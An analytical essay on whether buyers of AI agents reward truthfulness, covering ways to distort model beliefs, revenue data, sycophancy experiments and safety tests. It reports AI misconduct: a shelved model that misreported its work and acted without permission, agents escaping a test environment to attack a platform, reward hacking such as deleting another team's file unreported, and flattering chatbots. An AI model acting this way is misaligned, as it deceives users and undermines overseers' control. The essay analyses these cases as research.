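# Whether commercial demand for capable agents pushes AI models toward truthfulness

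## Model beliefs, ways to distort them, and who pays for models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and during training it stores a great deal of information, such as which drugs interact, how a programming library works, and who won an election. Many people know these models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions in conversation. Businesses increasingly use the same models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and acting on the results.

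Companies that sell agents earn money when the agents do useful work, which usually requires getting facts right. But a government may want a model to repeat an official version of history, an advertiser may want a favourable recommendation, and some safety researchers want a model to be wrong about how to make a weapon. Whether commercial pressure outweighs these interests depends partly on how much a falsehood hurts performance and partly on who pays for the model.

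### What a model believes and what it states

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can believe anything, but answering the commercial question does not require settling this. In the behavioural sense, a model believes a claim if it consistently acts and reasons on it, whether or not it ever states it. Suppose a model that plans delivery routes believes a bridge is closed. It will send vans another way and allow extra time, even if nobody mentions the bridge. If the model says the bridge is closed when asked but keeps sending vans across it, it does not believe the claim.

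Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards governing what AI systems may assert, take a similar view with one addition. They expect a good method of ascribing beliefs to predict what a system does where it acts competently, and also to match the computations that cause the behaviour. They then define three properties, which hold for every statement S:

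- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, because the system's beliefs may be false. If a bridge is open, a model that warns a driver it is closed is untruthful, but the model is still honest if it believes the warning, and dishonest if it believes the bridge is open. A system that never states or believes anything counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so a developer who wants a useful system must also want it to give answers. Truthfulness comes in degrees, because nobody can make many statements without sometimes being wrong.

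Accuracy and reliability are separate properties, and the ones a buyer can most easily measure. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the facts, so a model that is right about 95 bridges out of 100 is 95% accurate. Reliability is getting the job right every time. A model that plans a route correctly on Monday and gets the same route wrong on Tuesday is unreliable, however good its average. Neither measure helps much in finding a falsehood confined to one subject, because a model can give the same wrong answer about one bridge every day and still score well on both, particularly if the buyer's test never includes that bridge.

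Evans and colleagues also describe a problem with rewarding honesty alone. If a developer rewards a model both for being honest and for stating some falsehood, the model can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this "strategic delusion". It could happen by accident in training, or a developer could cause it deliberately so that the model passes an honesty check while misleading its users. They therefore prefer truthfulness as a standard, because an examiner can check a statement against the facts without working out what the model believes.

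They add that a developer could deploy such a model where its delusion misleads users most and causes the model the fewest problems. This matters a good deal for the commercial argument, because a false belief that never interferes with paid work does not reduce the model's performance. How often developers can keep a false belief from interfering is an empirical question.

### Where a distortion can enter

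A distortion is a deliberate change that makes a model believe or say something its makers have reason to think false or misleading. Unintended errors do not count. For example, GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Evans and colleagues discussed in 2021, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it imitated what people write.

A belief-level distortion changes what the model represents as true, while an output-level distortion changes only what it outputs. The type of distortion depends mostly on where someone intervenes.

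| Place | What someone does there | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes documents from the text the model first learns from, or adds slanted ones | Belief |
| Finetuning, a shorter round of further training | Trains the model on documents that treat a false claim as true, or rewards it for a wanted answer | Belief or only output, depending on the method |
| System prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of a conversation | Tells the model to favour or avoid a claim, or supplies false information | Usually only output; false information can work as a belief until the conversation ends |
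| Retrieved sources | Restricts or ranks the pages and files the model reads before it answers | What the model takes to be true for that task; what it learned in training stays |
| Output filter, a separate program that screens the model's text | Blocks or replaces an answer | Only output |

Finetuning is the hardest of these to classify from outside. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), developers try to change a model's beliefs by training it further on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Rewarding the model for a set reply in conversation may teach it only the reply. A tester can't distinguish the two results by asking one question, and has to set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, as the delivery routes depend on the bridge.

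Removing training data is also a slightly odd case, because it leaves a gap rather than a falsehood. The model may guess what is missing or infer it from data the censor overlooked.

The places also differ in how much work a change takes and how many users it affects. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, even for just one country or customer, but it has to train the model again to change what the model learned from its original training data. Evans and colleagues thought deliberate delusion would be especially easy if developers could alter beliefs temporarily and on demand. Putting false information in a prompt or a search result comes close to doing that.

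Their paper names three possible causes of a falsehood: developers who build a system that does not robustly aim at truth, people who instruct it to be less than truthful, and outside sources that mislead it. They would normally excuse a falsehood that came from misleading sources, but that excuse looks weak when the company chose the sources itself. In their analogy, a spokeswoman sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, and one might say that the company has lied even though she has not. Much the same is true when a company gives an honest model a selective search index.

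### Political, corporate and safety motives

Three invented cases show the main reasons for distorting a model, which are political, corporate and safety-related. In the first, a government whose army shelled a town in 1987 now licenses only models that blame the rebels for the shelling. In the second, a model's owner also owns a hotel chain and wants the model to describe the hotels as quieter than noise measurements show. In the third, a laboratory trains a wrong reaction temperature for a nerve agent into its model, so that a poisoner who talks the model out of refusing will still fail.

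The government and the hotel owner want people to hear a falsehood. They can do this by changing the model's output, and have little need for the model to believe the falsehood unless somebody starts checking models for honesty. The laboratory is worried about users who get past refusals and filters, so it needs the model itself to believe the wrong temperature. Safety distortions of this kind therefore have to change the model's beliefs, and an honest chemist working on a related problem might also run into them.

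Motives mix in practice. A company that blames the rebels in order to keep its licence has a corporate reason for a political distortion.

### Stating a falsehood and withholding a truth

Curated output means answers shaped to suit a government, owner, advertiser or policy as well as the user. If a guest asks a hotel owner's model whether a room facing the motorway is noisy, curated output could be a false claim that the room is quiet, a refusal to discuss noise, or a reply that guests praise the thick curtains and the breakfast. That last reply may be true, but it leaves the guest with the wrong idea.

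Only the first breaks the standard that Evans and colleagues propose. Their narrow truthfulness requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods, and almost always leaves it free to stay silent. Their broad truthfulness also requires the system to avoid misleading with true statements, to be clear and informative, and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. They would like systems to meet the broad version, but they base their standard on the narrow one because they think the broad one is too vague to enforce.

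"Truthful AI" proposes a partial remedy, truthfulness amplification, for misleading replies like the one about curtains. A user can ask the model whether a trusted third party would judge its last statement misleading, and if the third party would, a truthful model cannot answer no. This works well enough for a suspicious guest in a conversation, but it helps less when an automated travel agent books forty rooms overnight, unless the customer has built the question into the process.

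### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A false belief can cause more errors in an agent than in a chatbot, because much of what an agent produces goes into its own next step, while a chatbot's answer normally goes to a person, who may doubt it, look it up or ignore it. For example, a payroll agent that believes the employer's pension contribution is 12% of salary when it is 14% would calculate the wrong amounts, pay them, file a return that matches them, and write to the staff to explain them.

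Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 99%, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Raising *p* to 99.9% raises the hundred-step figure to about 90%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but it explains why someone who sells agents for long tasks cares about errors that a chatbot's users would tolerate.

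This does not apply to every distortion, because the formula spreads errors evenly over the steps, while a distortion is confined to a particular subject. The pension error damages every payroll run, but a false belief about who shelled a town in 1987 damages none of them. Compounding makes a falsehood more harmful only where paid work repeatedly relies on it.

The other difference is that people can often check an agent's results, such as whether code passes its tests, accounts balance or a parcel arrives. These checks give buyers grounds for complaint and developers a training signal that do not depend on whether anyone liked the answer. Clicks are a worse signal. Evans and colleagues write that training a system to win them could produce falsehoods optimised for that purpose, perhaps without the developer knowing. But some of agents' work is also hard to check. It may take years to find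 out that a forecast of a foreign government's intentions was wrong, and a biased shortlist of job applicants may never be discovered.

### Who pays

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the four parts of the company's business: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for enterprises, and APIs that charge by usage. An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Charges usually depend on the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and agents use many tokens. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst explains that as customers deploy more agents and the agents complete more steps, Anthropic collects more for each task.

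Anthropic depends mainly on this trade. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which covers the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. About $13.1 billion of that (roughly 80%) came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use. Many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, although the company has been moving large customers into multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In April, more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate above $1 million a year, according to Morningstar. Customers of that size consider cost as well as results, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes business buyers already pushing back on cost.

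OpenAI started with consumers but has moved quickly toward businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that businesses now brought in most of its revenue, up from about 40% at the start of 2026 (CNBC, cited in IT之家, *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务*, 2026). She had earlier expected business revenue to catch up with consumer revenue only at the end of the year. In July, business revenue grew 32% from the previous month and consumer revenue grew 20%. In November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, still said that the bulk of revenue came from businesses (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Neither executive gave an exact current share.

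The figure for OpenAI's total revenue is a little more certain. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Higher figures also circulate, but Mills (2026) corrected them in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

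Advertising is still a small part of this. Friar said in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) that ChatGPT ads were running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. That is 4% to 6% of $50 billion, and the higher figure may be a seasonal peak. But ad revenue has grown fast, from an annual rate of $1 billion in August. By contrast, Google and Meta, which also build large models, have long earned most of their revenue from advertising.

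Advertising also helps pay for the free version of ChatGPT, so the people who use a model are partly different from those who pay for it. OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Constantin reported that Brockman, in a memo to staff in early December, put near-term revenue ahead of user numbers, arguing that measures such as weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue". Businesses supply most of the revenue, and a distortion that reached only free users might not affect the work those businesses do.

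Governments are customers too, though none of these figures shows their share. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has offered state and local agencies in California its enterprise product with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage. Unlike other customers, a government can make rules for the companies it buys from. A government might need an agent that handles benefit claims accurately but still require chatbots to give a false account of its history.

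## The case that buyers of agents reward truth

In early 2026, several writers argued that AI companies have a financial reason to keep their models accurate. They were mainly interested in public opinion and whether chatbots would spread misinformation as social media had. Eric Levitz makes the most commercial version of the argument in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). A social media company sells attention, so it loses nothing when a conspiracy theory becomes popular on its site. AI companies mostly want to sell models that do useful work, and a law firm will not pay for a model that gets case law badly wrong.

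Levitz built on essays by Dan Williams and Dylan Matthews. Williams, a British philosopher, argued that AI companies compete for users of every country and political opinion, and that a company whose model gave unreliable information would lose them. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he also thought it very difficult to build a superintelligent system that is trustworthy on a vast range of topics but also spreads conspiracy theories. Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* quotes him calling the thesis "highly speculative" and saying that it rests mostly on his own use of the models.

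The journalist Dylan Matthews reaches a similar conclusion in *Pro-social media* without relying much on the market. He argues that models from rival companies describe the world in much the same way because developers train them on very similar, enormous collections of text. The only financial pressure he mentions is that companies may have to pay large sums to people whom a chatbot has drawn into delusions. He is also writing about ordinary users who ask a chatbot a question with little context. He sets aside heavy users who run twenty coding agents at once, though he allows that they may matter a great deal economically.

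The two explanations predict different results when a company tries to distort its model. If buyers keep models accurate, the company loses money. If similar training data keeps models alike, the company can change the data or train the model further, and its only expense is that work. Levitz cites a study of 1.6 million fact-checking requests on X, in which two rival chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, agreed in a majority of cases, but both explanations predict such agreement.

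People can agree on an account that isn't true. Matthews compares chatbots to American network television between the 1950s and the 1990s, when three networks gave most of the country a shared but limited and slanted picture of events. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation on buses.

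### The five premises

Applied to agents, the commercial argument needs five premises:

1. Companies earn money from agents when the agents succeed at tasks.
2. Agents need true beliefs to succeed.
3. A model's beliefs are connected, so a falsehood about one subject causes errors on others.
4. Buyers see the errors and switch to a competitor.
5. A company cannot cheaply confine a falsehood to the subjects or customers it is meant for.

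If all five hold strongly enough, a distortion costs a company more than it brings in, and competition pushes models toward truth.

The claim that developers earn money when their agents succeed is well supported. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, describes developers as building first for lawyers, investment bankers, consultants and other professionals who need accurate models, and the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI fits that description. But customers who pay by the token also pay for failed tasks, so a failure costs the developer money only if the customer later sends it less work.

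Agents need true beliefs only about the things their paid tasks depend on. The need to succeed at those tasks keeps their other beliefs accurate only if the two sets of beliefs are connected or falsehoods are hard to confine to one subject. Even on paid tasks, customers may be rewarding expert opinion rather than truth. Williams accepts that experts are sometimes wrong, and a client who shares their mistake won't complain about an agent that repeats it.

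Training a model to believe one falsehood can distort its other beliefs, because beliefs are connected. Suppose a developer trains a model to believe the invented government's claim that rebels carried out a shelling, when the government's own army did. The model has also read a newspaper's investigation that blamed the army. It may now treat that newspaper as unreliable and ignore its reports about the country's banks, which an investor's agent needs to know. Levitz writes that companies need models to "distinguish reliable sources of information from unreliable ones". This is a general skill, so making an exception for one subject could damage it in all the others.

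The model might instead accept the official account as an isolated exception and go on trusting the newspaper about everything else. Many people with strange political beliefs write excellent software. The columnist Richard Hanania (2026) doubts that a model could be good at coding and rational conversation while preferring a partisan social media account to the prestige press, though he poses this as a question. Researchers can answer it by giving a model a false belief and measuring what else changes.

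When training distorts only a model's output, the model still retains the fact that the army shelled the town, so there is no false belief to spread. A habit of deceiving might spread, though. Anthropic research published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Training a model to repeat an official lie might have a similar effect. But cheating on a task differs from following a rule about one historical event, and a model could learn the rule without learning to deceive in general.

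Buyers notice some failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 complaints about agents, mostly from sites that programmers use. An AI classifier labelled 1,566 of them as overeagerness and 622 as destructive actions. It presents these as user reports, not verified events, and about four in five involved no real damage or a recoverable loss. None of the listed categories is for false claims about history, politics or products. Users may rarely encounter such claims in their work or may not recognise them as false.

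Hanania argues that buyers care about usefulness far more than politics, so few will choose an AI model for its political slant. In 2021, for example, conservative influencers promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" that turned out to be a rebranded Chinese model normally sold for $119. He is probably right, but buyers who ignore politics when they choose a product will also put up with a political distortion in a useful one. He adds that propaganda works only on people who think they are getting honest information, so an openly flattering model would not sell. But that gives a company a reason to hide a distortion rather than avoid it.

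The remaining premise is that falsehoods are hard to confine. Levitz concedes that OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle build models that are accurate for businesses and comforting for everyone else, but he thinks that in practice even a little political bias damages a model's commercial value. He cites Elon Musk's trouble with Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. But that failure was crude and public. A company could put the official account of 1987 into the system prompt of its consumer chatbot without changing its business customers' agents. The commercial argument is weakest against distortions like this one, which need no retraining and reach only the customers the company chooses.

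### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an insurer's agent must get a hundred steps right to price insurance for a warehouse near a shelled town. If the reliability of each step fell from 99.9% to 99%, the agent's chance of success would fall from about 90% to about 37%.

A single false belief usually does something much narrower. It might affect only the step where the agent judges the risk of renewed fighting. If that step falls from 99.9% to 90% and the other 99 stay as they were, the chance of success is

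0.999⁹⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 82%.

Weakening one step multiplies the chance of success by 0.9 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.90, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. The number of steps that use the false belief matters far more. If ten steps use it and each fails independently, success falls to about 32%, which is worse than lowering every step to 99%. But the failures would tend to come together, since an agent that misjudges the rebels once will probably do so again. If the ten steps always succeed or fail together, success stays at about 82%. The true figure lies between 32% and 82%.

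A fall from 90% to 82% nearly doubles the number of failed tasks, which the insurer ought to notice. But if only a tenth of its tasks involve this country, its overall success rate falls by less than one percentage point, from 90.5% to 89.6%. To detect a difference that small by the usual statistical standard (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), the insurer would have to run about 17,000 tasks on the distorted model and the same number on an undistorted one. If it tested only tasks about that country, about 230 on each would be enough. A buyer who already suspects a particular subject can therefore find the distortion with fairly little testing, but one who looks only at average performance probably won't find it.

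### What a distortion costs the company

A simple formula puts the commercial argument in terms of money:

Annual loss = R × q × d × s

| Term | Meaning | Invented value | What determines the real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Annual revenue | $10 billion | Whether the company can sell a distorted model to some customers and an honest one to others |
| d | Share of revenue from tasks that touch the distorted topic | 10% | How much paid work uses the facts that governments and owners want to change |
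| q | Share of those tasks that the distortion makes fail | 0.1% or 30% | Whether a false belief stays isolated inside a model |
| s | Revenue lost for each dollar of failed work | 2 | Whether customers notice failures and switch |

If *s* were 1, the company would lose only the revenue from the failed tasks. With *s* at 2, customers also withdraw an equal amount of work that the agent was doing correctly.

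With these numbers, $1 billion of revenue comes from tasks that touch the topic. If the distortion makes 0.1% of them fail, $1 million of work goes wrong and the company loses $2 million a year, but if it makes 30% fail, the company loses $600 million. The insurer's agent has a false belief that spoils about 9% of these tasks, which would cost $180 million.

The company then has to compare the loss with the gain. Suppose a government will bar it from a market worth $100 million a year unless its model blames the rebels. Complying is an easy decision if it would lose the company $2 million, and refusing is easy if complying would lose it $600 million. Williams and Levitz are in effect claiming that the loss from most falsehoods is closer to the larger figure.

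The formula is too simple. Customers may ignore one extra failure in a thousand tasks but cancel their contracts over three in ten, so *s* is probably close to zero for a subtle distortion and well above 2 for a blatant one. The formula also has no term for scandal, although a customer might leave on learning of a distortion that never spoiled a task. Costs also add up across distortions, so fifty at $2 million each would cost $100 million, or more if they interfered with one another.

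### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Some evidence suggests that reliability affects which agents companies release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

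Buyers of agents have good reason to object to both faults. If an agent reports that a program passed tests the agent never ran, the customer may ship broken software. So OpenAI held back a more capable agent partly because its dishonesty would have hurt paying customers, roughly as the commercial argument predicts.

However, OpenAI explained the decision as a matter of safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the company wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Customers don't see the models that OpenAI uses only internally, so customer demand can't be the whole reason for the decision.

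The company also faced legal and public pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In July, its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

All of these pressures favored the same decision, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. A fault that bothers customers but not regulators would test the market better. A false account of a 1987 shelling would be a harder test, because safety rules of this kind don't cover it and few customers would lose money from it.

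### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes its results. One benchmark in the tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

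| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both depend on business customers. Google, which depends more on advertising, did worse. One would expect this pattern if buyers of agents reward reliability, but it comes from only a few companies, which differ in many other ways. For example, OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack. The figures are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but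 it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Developers seem able to reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The UK's AI Security Institute says that training techniques, and not just raw capability, substantially affect how much a model cheats, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But lower cheating rates don't show that customer demand caused the improvement, because a developer could also choose better techniques to satisfy its safety team or comply with the law.

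The models at the bottom of the table cheated in more than half of the runs, yet their makers released them, which is a problem for the commercial argument. Buyers may not have known about the cheating, or may have accepted it for a lower price. Most public safety data comes from developers' own tests, and Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risks of deploying particular models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If demand for reliability is strong, the worst models should now improve or lose customers.

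### From honest work to contested facts

Customers may be the reason that newer agents cheat less, but this only shows demand for honesty about the agent's own work. A buyer can check an agent's report against a log of what it did, and buyers want that report to be right whatever their politics. They have no such log for a historical event such as a shelling in 1987, and they may disagree about who was responsible.

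An agent can therefore report its work honestly while getting facts about the world wrong. The insurer's agent could list every file it read, ask permission whenever it should, and still blame the rebels. A developer can train agents to report their work accurately without first correcting the false history.

Anthropic's August research suggests that bad behaviour can spread from one setting to another, but good behaviour may not spread as easily. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, yet Faisal reports that they were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan also has benchmarks for sycophancy and ideological bias. Comparing those scores with the cheating rates, model by model, would test more directly whether models that work honestly are also more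 accurate on contested subjects.

*Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents a review of how models discuss their own makers, which deserves some caution because ChatGPT wrote it. The review describes a preregistered audit, for which the researchers fixed their method in advance. In it, models from four of seven providers framed controversies about their own makers more favourably than similar controversies about other companies. A favourable framing need not be false, and the developers may not have intended it. But the bias serves the sellers' interests, and commercial pressure has not removed it, perhaps because it rarely makes a paid task fail.

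## The case that buyers reward agreement, persuasion and sales

The commercial argument depends on the people who pay for a model wanting it to get things right, but some want something else. A person asking for advice may prefer a model that agrees with them, a political campaign wants votes, and an airline may pay a chatbot's owner to recommend its flights. If a company earns enough from customers like these, competition could make its models less truthful.

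Rozado argues in *The Age of AI Flattery* that AI companies need chatbot users to be satisfied and to come back, so growing competition may lead them to put engagement ahead of accuracy, as social media companies did. In an informal test of 2,400 conversations, a simulated user challenged each chatbot's advice on everyday subjects and another model judged the reply. Some chatbots flattered the user in about 10% of replies, and others in more than half.

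### Agreement

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Egorov and Sonin (2026) analyse it mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. In their model, an AI adviser knows more than the user about some fact that affects the user's interests, such as whether a tariff will create jobs. The adviser values both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

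A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a tariff is equally likely to create jobs or destroy them, and the user hopes it will create them. Over 100 such questions, an accurate adviser would report good news 50 times on average. A pleasing adviser who also reports good news in 40% of the cases where the truth is bad would report it 70 times, and 20 of those reports would be false.

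A sophisticated user knows about this habit. When they hear good news, they put the chance of new jobs at 50 in 70, or about 71%, so on average they are neither too hopeful nor too gloomy. But they still learn less than they would from an accurate adviser, because in 20 of the bad cases the adviser says the same thing as in the good ones, and the user can't tell them apart even by discounting the good news. A user who acts on whichever outcome seems likelier will be right 80 times out of 100 instead of every time.

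A naive user believes the adviser and is certain of new jobs in 70 cases out of 100. Another naive user, who hopes the tariff will fail, hears bad news in 70 cases. In 40 of the 100 cases, the two end up certain of opposite things, although they consulted the same adviser about the same facts. Egorov and Sonin find that users who underestimate the adviser's tilt become polarized in this way because they mistake the adviser's accommodation of their hopes for information.

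They also find that users who already know more get more informative advice, so the people who most need help get the least informative. Greater sophistication can make the advice itself worse, perhaps because sophisticated users discount good news, so the adviser has to exaggerate more to please them. The distortion does most harm to people whose hopes and expectations differ, such as someone who wants the tariff to create jobs but suspects it won't. This is the opposite of the usual worry about echo chambers, which is about people hearing what they already believe and want to be true.

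How far companies tilt their models toward agreeing with users depends on what users reward, and experiments on this seem at first to disagree. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, also found that sycophantic replies increased people's trust in a model and their intention to use it again.

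Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and a baseline with no special instructions. Each version answered neutral general-knowledge questions and a separate set of questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

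| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. The objective version scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the baseline. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the baseline. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or just the objective version's tone. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

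In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no evidence that people prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. Their 1,510 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much tax someone owed, in some cases after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that could be due to chance. Which model they used mattered more to them, and they were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

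These results fit together if people want about as much agreement as chatbots already provide. In the experiments where people preferred the sycophantic or baseline version, the alternative was probably less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann offered people more agreement than usual, and people didn't want it. If so, a company would gain nothing by adding flattery but might lose users by removing what is already there. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this imbalance has not grown since 2024. Rozado thought newer models flattered users more, but his test was much less thorough.

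Ordinary sycophancy also did less damage than most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart. The ordinary chatbot instead brought their decisions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it, like the sophisticated users in Egorov and Sonin's model. But the more sycophantic chatbot gave the right answer less often and left out more facts, which users can't recover by correcting for a slant. With that chatbot, the convergence almost disappeared.

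### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it more sycophantic than users would accept. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

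*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that users in trials preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the trial results and finished releasing it on April 25. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

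This is good evidence that flattery is not always profitable. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI gave up a version that had increased use in trials. But the most vocal users may not have been typical, since the people in the trials had liked it. OpenAI also went back only to its March version, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic.

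OpenAI later faced the opposite complaint. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users said it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then, users could choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI had already argued in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose may keep more of them happy, but it also lets those who want agreement choose it.

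### Agreement when results are checked

Sycophancy probably matters less when an agent does the work itself. The four versions of Naveed and Fain's model were about equally accurate on neutral questions, and their accuracy differed greatly only when a user argued for a wrong answer. An agent that reconciles invoices overnight rarely has a user to agree with. People also seem to want different things from this kind of help. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to ask for AI on problems with a right answer, and less likely to ask for it on moral ones.

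The same results weaken the case that demand for agents will make chatbots more honest. If sycophancy does not reduce accuracy on neutral tasks, a company can sell the same model to a business that wants correct invoices and to a person who wants reassurance. Neither customer gives the company much reason to change what it offers the other.

Agreement does harm when the agent relies on a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a manager tells an agent that sales fell because of a price rise, when the real cause was a broken payment page. A sycophantic agent may write a careful report about prices and leave the page broken.

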